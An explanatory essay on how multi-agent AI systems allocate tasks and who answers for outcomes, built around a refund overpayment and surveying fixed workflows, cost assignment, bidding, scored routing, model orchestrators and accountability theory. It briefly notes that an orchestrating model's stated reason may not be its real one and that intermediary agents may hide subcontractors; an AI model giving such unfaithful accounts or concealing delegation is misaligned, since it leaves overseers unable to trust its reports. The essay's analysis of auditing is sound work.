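# Transparent Task-Allocation Rules in Multi-Agent AI Systems and Accountability for Outcomes

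## How AI agents divide work, and what it means to answer for the result

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that share a job. An agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal by using tools or sending messages, often over many steps. The system's allocation rule determines which agent does which part. It can be a written table, an auction in which agents bid for tasks, a scoring formula, or a language model that decides case by case. The rule is transparent if people other than its makers can inspect it. People are interested in such rules largely because they want to know who must answer for a mistake.

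### A refund that goes wrong

Suppose a customer of an online shop buys two identical lamps for $480. One arrives broken, and she asks for $240 back. The shop handles refunds with an orchestrator, which is an agent or program that splits a job and hands the parts to other agents. One agent reads the claim and fills in a form, another checks the claim against the shop's refund policy, and another pays. Under the allocation rule, claims up to $250 go to a cheap policy agent, which checks only the dates and whether the item qualifies. Claims above $250 go to a more expensive one, which also compares the amount with the invoice.

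The orchestrator uses the $240 figure in the customer's message to pick the cheap policy agent. Meanwhile, the reading agent has copied the order total, $480, into the form. The policy agent finds that the claim was made in time and approves it, and the payment agent pays the $480 on the form.

The reading agent made the only plain error. The policy agent was not assigned to check the amount, and the payment agent did its part exactly. But one could equally blame the $250 threshold, or the decision to apply it to the amount in the message instead of the amount on the form, which was what the shop would pay. People were also responsible for parts of the system. An operations manager chose the threshold, a developer built the orchestrator, and an outside vendor supplied the reading agent.

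The handovers that lead from the customer's request to the payment agent form a delegation chain. This chain is short, but it would grow if the payment agent passed currency conversion to another firm's agent. The shop might not find out, because a middle agent may have commercial reasons to hide its supplier from its client, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They also argue that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the work. Here, the payment agent has a power to move money that the reading agent lacks. They borrow from organisation theory the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking. In a long chain of agents with wide zones, a small mismatch passes through many agents unquestioned. The $480 got through in roughly this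 way, since each request looked permissible to the agent that received it.

### The rule, the record and the reason

Suppose the shop tells its auditor that the allocation was transparent. It could mean that the rule is open, so anyone can read the $250 line. It could mean that an allocation record shows which agent got the task, from whom, on what inputs and under which version of the rule. Or it could mean that someone can explain why this claim went to the cheap policy agent. The shop can have any one of these without the other two.

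If the threshold is in the staff handbook but the shop keeps no logs, the auditor can work out where a $240 claim and a $480 claim should each have gone. But she can't tell which figure the orchestrator used, so she can't determine whether it followed the rule or why the cheap agent got the job.

Now suppose there is a record but no disclosed rule, because the shop rents its orchestrator from a vendor who keeps the scoring formula secret. The log entry for the claim lists the time, the input of $240, the agent chosen and "version 14" of the formula. The auditor knows what happened, and with the vendor's help she could rerun the decision and get the same answer. She still doesn't know what version 14 is, or whether it was a sensible way to route refunds. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) argues that many systems for logging automated decisions hold enough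 to replay a decision but too little to judge whether the process behind it was appropriate. Solozobov, an independent researcher, bases this claim on analysis rather than an experiment, but the distinction doesn't depend on one.

A system can also give a reason without having a rule or keeping a full record. Suppose the orchestrator is a language model that follows no fixed rule, writes "routine claim, low value, standard agent will do" and stores nothing else. An auditor can read that reason but has no rule or record to test it against, and it may not be the real one. Tomašev and colleagues, citing earlier experimental work, warn that the reasoning a model writes out in natural language does not always match its internal state. The auditor should therefore treat the stated reason with caution.

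With a fixed rule and a record of the inputs, it is fairly easy to see why an agent was assigned a task. The cheap agent got it because $240 is below $250. The reason for the rule itself is harder to see. In Solozobov's example from fraud detection, a transaction with a risk score of 0.72 passes because the threshold for human review is 0.75. If it turns out to be fraudulent, the investigator has to ask whether the model scored it correctly and whether 0.75 was the right threshold for that type of transaction. The comparison is fully visible, but it doesn't answer either question. The fixed rule does ensure that the company announced how it would decide and then decided that way every time, which has some value even when the threshold is a bad one.

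### What it is to answer for something

Accountability is a relation between people or organisations. The definition that has most influenced writing about algorithms comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Under this definition, as set out in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), an actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and possibly impose sanctions. Applying the definition means specifying who answers to whom, for what, and under which circumstances.

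In the refund case, the actor might be the shop's head of customer service and the forum its finance director. The actor might have to answer for the lost $240 or, more seriously, for a set-up in which the amounts of small claims go unchecked. If the error had instead left the customer $240 short, she would have belonged in the forum, perhaps with a consumer agency representing her. The consequence could be anything from an awkward meeting to a cancelled contract. Cooper and colleagues add that the actor need not be the person who caused the harm. Institutions also designate people because they have the money to pay, are senior enough, or can explain what happened.

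Being accountable for an outcome is therefore different from causing it. The reading agent's wrong figure was a cause of the overpayment, but nobody would expect that agent to answer for it. Humans who cause harm are not always to blame either. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), who study how people judge causes when several agents act together, give the example of a marksman who killed someone but acted reasonably if the victim would otherwise have endangered lives.

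On a common view, held by Dennis Thompson among others, people are morally responsible for an outcome insofar as they caused it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The operations manager who set the $250 threshold therefore has an excuse if she couldn't have known that the orchestrator would apply it to the wrong figure, but not if a colleague had warned her about this in March.

Legal liability concerns who must compensate others or pay a penalty, and a company can be liable even if no individual in it did anything blameworthy. People often treat liability and responsibility as the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists several philosophers who object that asking only who has to pay leaves out much of what responsibility is useful for, including answerability.

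A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to reconstruct and judge what happened. A shop could be auditable but accountable to nobody if it kept immaculate logs that no outsider had the standing to demand. Without logs, it could still apologise, absorb the loss and discipline a manager, though the forum would have to take its explanation on trust. Cooper and colleagues treat transparency as necessary for finding the responsible parties but insufficient for accountability, which seems right. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, similarly separates responsibility, which is contributing to an outcome, from accountability, which is having to answer or face sanctions for it.

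Agents can have duties, but people and organisations answer for how those duties turn out. The policy agent, for example, had a duty to check dates, and we can sensibly ask whether it did. Tomašev and colleagues, by contrast, call agents "accountable" for everything they have taken on, including work they subcontract. In their scheme, if agent C causes a loss, agent B, which had the contract with the client, must answer for it and then seeks recourse from C. Agents post bonds and carry reputation scores. But the bond money belongs to a person or organisation, and a firm loses business when its agent's reputation score is ruined. On this reading, calling an agent "accountable" is a way to pass a claim along a chain until it reaches a party that can bear it.

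The opposite mistake is to put a human in the chain just to have someone to blame. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has no meaningful control over the outcome and is there to absorb the liability. A clerk who has to click "approve" on four hundred refunds an hour would be an example. Naming a person does little for accountability unless that person could have changed the result.

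### The problem of many hands

The refund case is a small instance of what Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the problem of many hands. Because many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson (2004) says in a later version of the essay, *The Problem of Many Hands*, that the difficulty arises "even in principle", so better investigation would not be enough to remove it.

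Thompson rejects the two usual ways of assigning responsibility. Under the hierarchical approach, the person at the top answers for everything. He observes in the 2014 article that, in practice, a leader "takes responsibility" and suffers few consequences, and the search for anyone else stops. Under the collective approach, the organisation answers. He accepts fining organisations but objects to holding *only* organisations responsible, because then either all the members are equally to blame or all are excused, whatever each of them did. He prefers personal responsibility, judged by what a person caused, knew and was free to do, and he thinks it applies more widely than people assume. It also comes in degrees, so one official can be more responsible than another without anyone having to work out shares of compensation.

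Whether we can find a responsible person depends largely on how we describe the outcome. There may be no individual who caused the environmental damage from a huge oil spill, but there may well be one who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. In the lamp case, saying that the shop's AI overpaid a customer doesn't identify anyone, but saying that claims under $250 went to payment with no check on the amount identifies whoever divided up the work.

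Thompson concedes that this approach has limits, because the harm from an organisational failure can exceed the sum of its members' contributions. He proposes investigating the failure and then naming specific people to oversee the organisation's design, so that everyone knows whom to blame next time. He admits the irony that this adds to the many hands already involved. Thompson was writing about governments, but an allocation rule for software agents is also a piece of organisational design. It determines who does what, and somebody can own it. An open rule with a named owner might therefore do more to identify the responsible person than to identify the faulty agent.

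In a 1996 paper, Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited all four for machine learning.

The first barrier is the problem of many hands, which Nissenbaum found at several levels. Companies produce software without any one person being responsible for all the decisions; separate groups write separate modules; programs depend on other programs; and hardware adds its own faults. She wrote that the most visible causes of a mishap "do not converge with its locus of decision making". The payment agent is the visible cause of the $480, but the decision that mattered was about a threshold, perhaps made months earlier. Machine learning makes the problem worse because a system may contain pre-trained models that are themselves the work of many hands. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing harms through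 such components as a technical challenge that people can address. Experiments are needed to test whether this is true for chains of agents.

Nissenbaum's next barrier is the "bug", an error that everyone treats as a natural hazard, so nobody has to answer for it. Statistical systems have made this excuse more plausible. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with a promised accuracy of 94%. As long as it performs as promised, its developers can call each misdiagnosis expected. The reading agent's vendor could say the same about a misread total. That may be fair, but someone still made the allocation decision to send the output of an agent with a known error rate straight to payment.

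Another barrier to accountability is the use of the computer as a scapegoat. Once people can say "the agent made a mistake," they tend to stop looking for a human explanation. Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal part but has no intent. The last barrier is ownership without liability, where software companies sell a product but disclaim responsibility for it in the terms of service.

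An open allocation rule could help with the problem of many hands if a record goes with it, and it makes scapegoating harder if it names its human author. It does nothing about a vendor's disclaimer. It could also give everyone except the person who wrote it a new excuse, "I followed the rule". In long chains, an investigator may learn little from the rule at the top about who did the work at the bottom. Tomašev and colleagues describe an "accountability vacuum" there, and want a permanent record of who delegated what to whom, because no user can reasonably be expected to audit a sub-agent several handovers away. Theorists distinguish a responsibility gap, in which no agent counts as responsible for the outcome, from diffusion of responsibility, in which two or more agents do and none stands out.

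Checking and recording every handover adds delay and computing cost, which Tomašev and colleagues call a "reliability premium", and they expect price competition to tempt agents into skipping the checks. They also want systems to reassign work midway when an agent slows down or fails, and a simple rule that anyone can read in advance may leave little room for that. Evaluating an open allocation rule therefore requires evidence on both whether it makes it easier to establish who must answer for a result and how much speed, money and flexibility people give up in return.

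## How the main allocation rules work, and what an outsider can check

How much an auditor can establish about an assignment depends on the kind of rule that produced it. Six kinds are common, and many systems mix them. For example, a shop might use a written table to route refunds to one group of agents, then let a language model divide the work within the group. The kinds differ in what the operator can publish before work starts and what an auditor can recompute afterwards. Each kind leaves some information hidden from the auditor, but which information can vary.

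### Fixed roles in a written workflow

The simplest rule lists the steps and names an agent for each. The refund shop uses a rule like this, with the $250 line determining which of the two policy agents gets a case. MetaGPT, a framework for building teams of language-model agents, also uses fixed roles. *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) describes it as using standardised procedures to organise the work and verify intermediate results.

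The operator can publish such a rule in full in advance. An auditor who has the inputs and the right version of the table can then look up where each claim should have gone, without software or the operator's help.

The auditor can't look up how a rule's inputs were determined. A rule such as "refunds up to $250 go to the cheap policy agent" applies only after something has decided that a message is a refund claim and that its amount is $240. In the lamp case, the choice of figure was part of the problem. If a language model sorts the incoming messages, the open table depends on a judgement that nobody can look up. The same message, "could I have $240 off my next order instead?", might go to refunds on Monday and to sales on Tuesday. The auditor therefore needs the category and figure that the orchestrator used, as well as the customer's words.

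A table also covers only the cases its author thought of. Suppose a developer has arranged that when the cheap policy agent goes offline, its claims go to whichever agent answers first. That fallback is part of the allocation rule, even if it appears in the code but not in the staff handbook. With a complete allocation record, the auditor can find these cases mechanically by looking for claims where the agent in the record differs from the agent in the table.

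### Least-cost assignment

The operator could instead estimate what each agent would cost on each task and let a program find the cheapest way to cover all the tasks. With three agents and three tasks, one task each, the costs in cents might be these:

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Z | 5 | 6 | 9 |

A greedy program repeatedly picks the cheapest pairing of an unassigned agent and an unassigned task. It would give task 1 to X for 2 cents and task 2 to Z for 6, which leaves Y with task 3 for 8, a total of 16 cents. The cheapest assignment gives task 1 to Y for 3 cents, task 2 to Z for 6 and task 3 to X for 6, a total of 15. X gets task 3 because it saves 2 cents over Y there, but only 1 cent on task 1. This assignment looks wrong to anyone who considers only task 1, which X does for less than Y.

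In general, if c(i, j) is the cost of agent i on task j, the rule picks the one-to-one matching σ of agents to tasks with the smallest sum of c(i, σ(i)). The operator can publish this formula, how it breaks ties and how it estimates costs. An operator could also publish the rule "take the lowest-cost free pair", which can give a different matching from the same costs, so the statement "our system minimises cost" isn't precise enough to check.

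An auditor who has the cost table can repeat the calculation. Three agents and three tasks allow only six matchings, with totals of 15, 16, 16, 17, 18 and 18 cents. Ten agents and ten tasks allow more than 3.6 million, but she can still check the result by hand, without trusting the operator's software, by using a short proof. In the three-task example, tasks 1, 2 and 3 are given prices of 2, 4 and 6 cents, and agents X, Y and Z are given surcharges of 0, 1 and 2 cents. Every cost in the table is at least the task's price plus the agent's surcharge. For Y on task 2, for example, the cost is 7 and the sum is 5. Any matching uses every task and every agent exactly once, so it must cost at least 2 + 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 15 cents, which means the 15-cent matching is the cheapest. Standard methods for solving the problem also produce these prices and surcharges. An operator could store them with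 each assignment so that anyone with the cost table could confirm that no cheaper one was available.

Suppose that Z's true cost for task 2 is 8. The best matching is then Y on task 1, X on task 2 and Z on task 3, at a total cost of 16, while the matching the program chose costs 17. The program applied the rule correctly to a false input. An auditor who repeats the calculation with the same table will get the same answer and the same proof, which are valid only for the false figures in that table.

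She can work out how much the false figure mattered. Z gets task 2 whenever its stated cost is below 7, so stating 6 instead of 8 changed the outcome, but stating 7.5 would not have. But she needs evidence from outside the calculation, such as bills for Z's earlier work, to discover that 6 was false. The mistake also moved X from task 2 to task 3. If X then does task 3 badly, the record will show X as the agent that failed, and an investigator may never think to ask about Z's costs.

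### Announcement and bidding

Least-cost assignment requires somebody to know every agent's costs. In a bidding system, the agents supply that information themselves. The classic design comes from *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980), which deals with networks of computers that solve a problem together. Its main example is a simulated network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic.

A computer that has a task to hand out becomes its manager and broadcasts an announcement. The announcement briefly describes the task, sets conditions for bidders, lists what a bid must contain and gives a deadline. In Smith's example, node 25 needs sensor data. It invites bids from nodes in area A that have a sensor, and each bid must give the node's position and the name and type of each sensor. Every node that receives the announcement checks whether it meets the conditions. It also ranks the announcement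 against others it has received, here by how near the manager is. Node 42 bids and lists three sensors. The manager tries to choose a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable variety of sensors. It awards a contract to node 42 and tells it to use two of the three. Node 42 could then split the task and announce the parts, which would make it a manager too and add a link to the delegation chain.

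Each assignment therefore depends on the contractor's choice to bid and the manager's choice among the bids. An operator can publish the message formats and the procedures both sides use to rank their options. These procedures are worth checking because, in Smith's own program, a manager without a special procedure preferred the bid that asked for the least extra information, a criterion that has little to do with how well the bidder would do the job.

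To recompute an award, an auditor needs every bid and its arrival time, because the order of the bids can change the winner. To save time, Smith's protocol lets a manager award the contract as soon as it has a satisfactory bid, so a better bid that arrives a second later loses.

An auditor also needs to know why some agents didn't bid. Only idle nodes bid, so a capable agent that was busy doesn't appear on the manager's list. Smith added an optional feature that lets a manager demand an immediate reply from every node, which may answer that it is busy, that it is ineligible or that it ranked the task low. Smith wanted managers to be able to find out why nobody had bid, but an auditor could use the same replies to find out why a job didn't go to the agent that usually does it.

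Smith kept the number of messages down, which left fewer records. Managers don't notify losing bidders, and no central office registers contracts, although one did in an earlier system. Each contractor stores the name of its manager and each manager stores the names of its contractors, so an investigator could follow the chain in either direction if every node still had its records. But nodes keep finished contracts only for a while, to help with recovery if a manager fails. When a contractor fails, its manager detects this, announces the task again and gives it to another node, which makes a sensor network robust. In the refund shop, the agent that did the job may therefore not be the one that first won it, and the only evidence of the switch might be in one manager's memory.

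The protocol does not check whether a bid is true. Bidders describe their own abilities and decide whether they are eligible. This was reasonable for machines that were all working on the same problem. If agents from competing firms bid for paid work, some may inflate their claims, and even a perfect record of the auction will include those claims unchecked.

### Scored routing

A router scores each available model for a given request and picks the model with the highest score. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) describes one such design from start to finish. The scores in this design come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for one or declare a tie.

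Gu converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar prompts into 30 clusters, which serve as task types. The win rate w(m, c) of model m on type c is the number of comparisons of that type it won divided by the number it took part in. The tie rate d(c) is the share of comparisons of that type that ended in a tie. Gu treats a high tie rate as a sign that the type is ambiguous or that the models disagree, and therefore that the work needs more care.

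Suppose a customer asks the shop whether the guarantee still covers a lamp that broke after 13 months. The router predicts the task type, perhaps "consumer rights", and displays it with a rationale or a confidence level so that the user can correct it. It picks the model with the highest win rate for that type, say model A with 0.46 over model B with 0.41. It then checks whether the tie rate exceeds a threshold, say 0.30. If the tie rate is 0.32, the router names B as a possible auditor of A's work and turns on safeguards, such as a clarifying question to the customer or a demand for sources. If it is 0.28, A works alone. The router shows the user its strategy and how the win rate and tie rate led to the choice. It writes a log entry, and A answers the question.

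Unlike a free-form explanation, the displayed reason gives the actual comparison behind the router's choice: it chose A because 0.46 is more than 0.41. The displayed reason doesn't show why the question was classified as "consumer rights", and a different classification could have led to a different model.

An operator could publish the task types, the win rates, the tie rates and the threshold. Recomputing a particular choice is harder, because Gu's log entry holds only the task type, the model or models chosen, the tie rate, the safeguards and any later repair or handover. It omits the win rates, the threshold and the version number of the score table. If the operator updates the scores every month, an auditor who arrives in June can't tell from the entry whether A led in March. The entry also gives the task type as it stood after any correction, so the auditor can't tell whether the router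 or the user chose it. An operator could fix these gaps by adding a few fields to the entry.

Privacy protections also limit what an auditor can check, and this problem is harder to solve. Under Gu's protocol, the operator keeps as little data as possible, deletes users' data on request and adds noise to how often it logs sensitive types of task. This protects a customer who asks about a medical device or a debt. But the auditor can't repeat the classification without the text of the request, and because noise is deliberately added to the log, she can't treat a missing entry as proof that nothing happened.

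The scores also need scrutiny, even when the arithmetic is right. Ties count in the denominator of the win rate. Suppose that out of 100 comparisons model A wins 40, loses 20 and ties 40, while model B wins 45, loses 50 and ties 5. The router prefers B, although B lost more than twice as often as A. The tie rate is ambiguous too, since two good answers to an easy question can also tie, and Gu accepts that it doesn't measure true difficulty. The votes record which answers people on a public website liked, which is only indirect evidence of which model applies a shop's refund policy correctly.

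Gu's evidence for the design comes from two prediction tests. Knowing the task type made it easier to predict which model would win a comparison and how difficult a prompt would be on a scale from 1 to 10. This supports the idea that models have different strengths on different types of task. But the test of winners also used information about the two answers, which a router doesn't have when it chooses a model. Neither test measured whether users or auditors make better decisions when they can see the reasons.

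### An orchestrating model's own judgement

Many orchestrators use a language model instead of a formula to assign work. The model takes in the job and descriptions of the available agents, then assigns each part of the job to an agent. The operator can publish the model's instructions and the list of agents, but these don't determine the assignment, and the model may divide the same job differently on a second run.

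A designer can still build a good deal of structure around such a judgement. In AutoSwarm, a system from the University of Hong Kong, a planning model proposes a team from a catalogue of agent profiles and must justify each role by stating what would be lost without it. The system then divides the work into what Li and colleagues call task units, each with a goal, an expected result, conditions for accepting that result and a link to the larger objective it serves. Each unit also has a responsible agent, which does and revises the work, and a supervising agent, which normally reviews the result and must combine it with the others. Li and colleagues write that the supervising agent "retains accountability" for the larger objective, which here amounts to a duty to review and combine the results.

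Each unit of work moves through four states: ready, in progress, in review and done. The system accepts a result only if the result meets the written conditions and the reviewer approves it. A unit that depends on other results can't start until reviewers have accepted all of them. If an agent fails or takes too long, the supervising agent can ask for clarification, arrange a replacement or change the dependencies between units, and the system updates its shared state to match.

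In the lamp case, the unit for reading the claim could have included the condition "the refund amount matches the request and the invoice". The reading agent submits $480. If the reviewer rejects the form, the shop pays nothing. If the reviewer approves it, an investigator can see which agent approved a figure that didn't meet the written condition. If nobody wrote the condition, she can see which supervising agent set up the unit without it. Each case gives her a place to start investigating, which a bare list of assignments would not.

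These arrangements also seem to help agents get the work right. Li and colleagues tested the system on 117 crafting problems from a simulated version of the game Minecraft. It solved 87, compared with 82 without the written requirements for each unit, 72 without the supervisors' reviews, and 71 for a single agent. They ran each version once, so a gap of five problems could easily be luck, but a gap of 15 is harder to dismiss. In a separate programming task, a single agent left a required component as an empty stub, whereas AutoSwarm gave that component a dedicated owner, which delivered it. The experiments measured whether the agents completed their tasks, not how well an outsider could trace a failure.

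The record of task units doesn't show why the planning model chose one agent over another. The model can generate a reason, but it may not be the real one. An auditor can test a reason such as the refund shop's "routine claim, low value, standard agent will do" by changing the facts it mentions and running the decision again.

She first reruns the original claim twenty times, because the model's choices vary, and finds that the cheap policy agent gets it 19 times. Then she raises the amount to $4,800 and changes nothing else. If the cheap agent still gets the claim 18 times out of 20, the low value can't have mattered much, regardless of the orchestrator's written explanation. Next she returns the amount to $240 and reverses the order in which the instructions list the agents. If the cheap agent now gets the claim only five times, it was probably chosen before because it was listed first,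 a reason missing from the orchestrator's explanation.

This test can only be run with the same model, instructions and surrounding text, and the vendor may have since withdrawn the model. It shows how the orchestrator behaves when the facts change, which is good evidence about what influences it but doesn't reveal its inner workings. A stated reason that passes the test was at least relevant, though other things may have mattered too. A reason written before the choice may have influenced it, because a language model takes its own earlier text into account as it continues, but a reason written afterwards can't have.

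An orchestrator's stated reason for an allocation is, by itself, weak evidence of its actual reason. It is more useful as a statement about the case, which an auditor can check. For example, if the orchestrator recorded that a customer's claim was routine, but the customer had made nine similar claims that month, that statement is false, and the shop has to explain why its system spent money based on it.

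### An orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning

An operator can also train an orchestrator by reinforcement learning. The orchestrator makes choices, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its parameters to make well-rewarded choices more likely. The resulting rule consists of thousands or millions of parameters, and no single one corresponds to anything like the $250 line.

If the operator publishes the reward formula, an outsider can sometimes use it to predict how the orchestrator will behave. For example, if the shop rewards its orchestrator for the number of claims closed per dollar of computing and doesn't penalize overpayments, small claims will probably get little checking. The operator can also publish the training method and the parameters, but an outsider won't be able to predict future assignments by reading them.

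Rerunning a past decision is easier than understanding it. An auditor needs the saved parameters, the inputs and, in many systems, the random number that the program drew. *Fairness-Driven Explainable Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmood, Shahbazian and Trubitsyna, uses a common method in which the chance of each action grows exponentially with its estimated value. With two actions valued at 2 and 1, the program picks the higher-valued one about 73% of the time. Without the random number, the auditor can confirm that an assignment was possible but not that the program would have made it. If the orchestrator keeps learning while it works, the auditor also needs the parameters as they were when the decision was made.

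Mahmood and colleagues tried to make explainability part of the training. In their simulation, ten agents of varying ability learned to choose among 100 tasks of varying difficulty, a setting very different from a language model orchestrating other agents. Their method raised the average explainability score from 0.219 to 0.931 and a fairness score from 0.206 to 0.921, while the average reward fell from 8.913 to 7.726, or about 13%. Because the training enforced explainability and fairness together, the results can't show how much of that loss was due to explainability.

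The score probably does not measure explainability in any sense that an auditor would care about. The method ignores the sign of each action's estimated value and measures how concentrated the values are. Two actions valued at 5 and 5 score 0, while two valued at 9 and 1 score about 0.53. The score therefore rises when one action stands out, whether or not anyone can explain why. Because the method ignores signs, values of −9 and 1 also score about 0.53, even though the agent will almost never take the action that stands out.

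An outsider can learn more by experiment, as with a language model, and a small trained program is usually much cheaper to run. She could raise the claim from $1 to $1,000, holding everything else fixed, and note where the orchestrator switches from the cheap policy agent to the expensive one. If it switches at $310, she has found a threshold that nobody wrote down. The threshold may differ for a customer with a long history or at a busy hour, so she would have to repeat the test for the combinations that matter to her.

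### "Why not give this to them?"

Someone who objects to an assignment usually has another one in mind, and a contrastive explanation compares the two. In the cost example, X's owner might ask why X didn't get task 1. With X on task 1, the total cost would be at least 16, compared with 15 for the chosen assignment. Anyone with the cost table can check this.

The answer is harder to give when the people doing the work have their own interests. *‘Why Didn’t You Allocate This Task to Them?’* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2024) describes an allocator for human teams whose members know how burdensome each task is for them but have only a rough idea of how burdensome it is for their colleagues. The allocator has this information for everyone. It simulates a negotiation in which it makes the first offer and the team members then make offers in turn. An offer stands only if everyone accepts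 it, and nobody may repeat an earlier one. The allocator works backwards from the last possible offer, checking at each point whether anyone would do better by rejecting it, to find an allocation that everyone would accept. It then proposes that allocation, so the team doesn't have to negotiate.

In their worked example, two people, here called Ann and Ben, share five tasks. The program gives tasks 1, 3 and 4 to Ann and tasks 2 and 5 to Ben. Ben thinks task 5 is as much work as the other four together and asks to do only that. The program responds by playing out the negotiation from Ben's proposal, using everyone's true costs. Ann would reject it. The program would then offer Ben tasks 4 and 5, which would fail too. Ann would then propose that Ben do tasks 2, 4 and 5, and everyone would have to accept, leaving Ben with three tasks instead of two. Zahedi and colleagues argue that an explanation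 of this kind always exists if the program has the true costs, because if there were none, the program would have proposed Ben's allocation, or one as good for him, at the start.

Two studies tested the idea on students. In one, 38 participants imagined dividing three cooking tasks between a chef and a sous-chef, and five parts of a class project between a senior and a junior student. In the other, 40 graduate students considered how two researchers should share three parts of a paper. Participants could call the program's allocation fair or pick one of two or three alternatives. The allocation was rated fair by 84.2% for the cooking, 86.4% for the class project and 55% for the paper.

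People who objected in the cooking and class-project scenarios rated three explanations: the simulated negotiation, a list of all the costs of every allocation, and a bare assertion that the others wouldn't accept the alternative and that it might harm the team's performance. They rated the negotiation most convincing and the assertion least convincing, and the differences were significant (p = 0.001). Ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand didn't differ significantly. But few people had objected, and the statistics imply only 27 ratings in all, or about nine for each explanation.

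An earlier version of the study, Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *'Why didn't you allocate this task to them?'*, gives the averages on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Scenario | Explanation | Understandable | Convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Bare assertion | 4.5 | 2.33 |
| Cooking | Full list of costs | 4.3 | 4 |
| Cooking | Simulated negotiation | 4.5 | 4 |
| Class project | Bare assertion | 4.4 | 2.8 |
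| Class project | Full list of costs | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Class project | Simulated negotiation | 3.8 | 4.4 |

For the cooking tasks, the simulated negotiation was no more convincing than a plain list of costs. It did better on the class project, which had five tasks and so a long list of costs. The safest conclusion is that people want more of an explanation than "the others would refuse". It is less clear whether a simulated negotiation works better than showing the costs, but it reveals less about what colleagues' costs are, and some teams would value that privacy.

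The study concerns human teams and applies only partly to software agents, which have no grievance when they get a dull task. The person who asks "why not the expensive policy agent?" is more likely to be an auditor or a customer who wants to know whether the choice was right, and a convincing explanation doesn't establish that. Zahedi and colleagues also don't consider deception, and they assume that the allocator has the true costs. Given Z's false 6 in the cost example, the allocator would give a quite persuasive contrastive explanation for the wrong assignment.

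Schneider, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CE-MRS*, studied contrastive explanations when the inputs may be wrong. Each of the 22 participants reviewed six plans for four emergency robots with seven tasks. The researchers had planted five errors in the data behind four of the plans. Participants could ask why a certain robot wasn't on a certain task. The program then worked out the alternative plan and reported whether it was feasible, how much longer it would take, and the relevant facts about the robots. In one sample explanation, a task would take far longer with the dump truck, which moves at 4 metres per second, than with the ambulance, which is listed at 40 but should be 8. Anyone who knows the robots can see the mistake because the explanation includes the speed the program used.

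Participants with these explanations corrected 62.7% of the errors on average, while those whose explanations mostly compared times in a table corrected 29.5%. Neither group was good at judging whether its finished plan was right. Participants judged correctly in 18.2% of cases with the fuller explanations and in 22.7% with the tables, and three quarters of the plans in the group with fuller explanations still contained at least one error. Explanations that display the inputs can help people find false ones, but Schneider and colleagues give no reason to think that people can tell when they have found them all.

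### The six rules compared

The table below assumes that the operator publishes as much as the rule allows and keeps a full allocation record. "Repeatable" means that an auditor with the record can reproduce the assignment. The entries in the inputs column are the weakest because a rule can't ensure that the figures it uses are accurate.

| Rule | Known in advance | Repeatable | Inputs verifiable | Reassignments recorded | Version identifiable |
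|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles in a workflow | Yes, in full | Yes, by hand | Amounts and dates, yes; a model's classifications, less so | Only if the operator also logs fallbacks and exceptions | Yes, if each table has a number |
| Least-cost assignment | The formula and tie-break, but not the outcome until the costs are in | Yes, with the stored costs | Only against outside evidence, such as past bills | Yes, if the operator stores the costs and result of every rerun | Yes, for the formula, the solver and the cost estimates |
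| Announcement and bidding | Message formats and ranking procedures | Yes, with every bid and its arrival time | Weakly, as bidders describe themselves | Yes, as new awards, but scattered among the managers | The protocol, yes; each manager's ranking procedure needs its own number |
| Scored routing | Task types, scores and threshold | Yes, with the text of the request and the score table | Anyone can recount public votes, but these may measure the wrong thing | Yes, if the log has a field for handovers | Yes, if the log names the score table and threshold |
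| A model's own judgement | Only the instructions and the list of agents | Not reliably | The facts of the case, yes; the stated reason, only by experiment | Yes, if the system keeps something like task units | Only if the vendor names the exact model and keeps it available |
| A trained orchestrator | The reward and training method, but not the choices that result | Yes, with the parameters, inputs and random draw | No better than the data that feeds it | Only through a separate log | Yes for a frozen copy; hard if it keeps learning |

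## Formal results on which rules leave one agent responsible

A good allocation record lists every agent that handled a claim, and several of them may have been able to stop a bad payment. Whether only one agent is responsible depends on how the procedure divides the power to decide. Logicians and game theorists have studied which procedures always leave exactly one agent responsible. Their main result is that such a procedure must, at some point, give the whole decision to a single agent.

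### Responsibility as the power to prevent

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, start from the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. On their strict reading, an agent is responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the way to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did.

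The formal model represents a procedure, called a mechanism, as a decision tree. At each fork, one agent chooses a branch, and each end point has an outcome. Agents move one at a time and know all the earlier moves. To find where an agent could have prevented an outcome, one starts by marking every end point whose outcome is different. Working backwards, one then marks each of the agent's own forks if at least one branch leads directly to a marked point, and each fork belonging to another agent only if all its branches do. From any marked point, the agent could have prevented the outcome.

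Suppose an analyst agent can reject a payment or pass it to a reviewer agent, which then approves or rejects it. There are three possible paths:

| What happens | Who could have prevented the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst rejects | Nobody | Responsibility gap |
| The analyst passes it on and the reviewer rejects | The reviewer | One responsible agent |
| The analyst passes it on and the reviewer approves | The analyst and the reviewer | Diffusion of responsibility |

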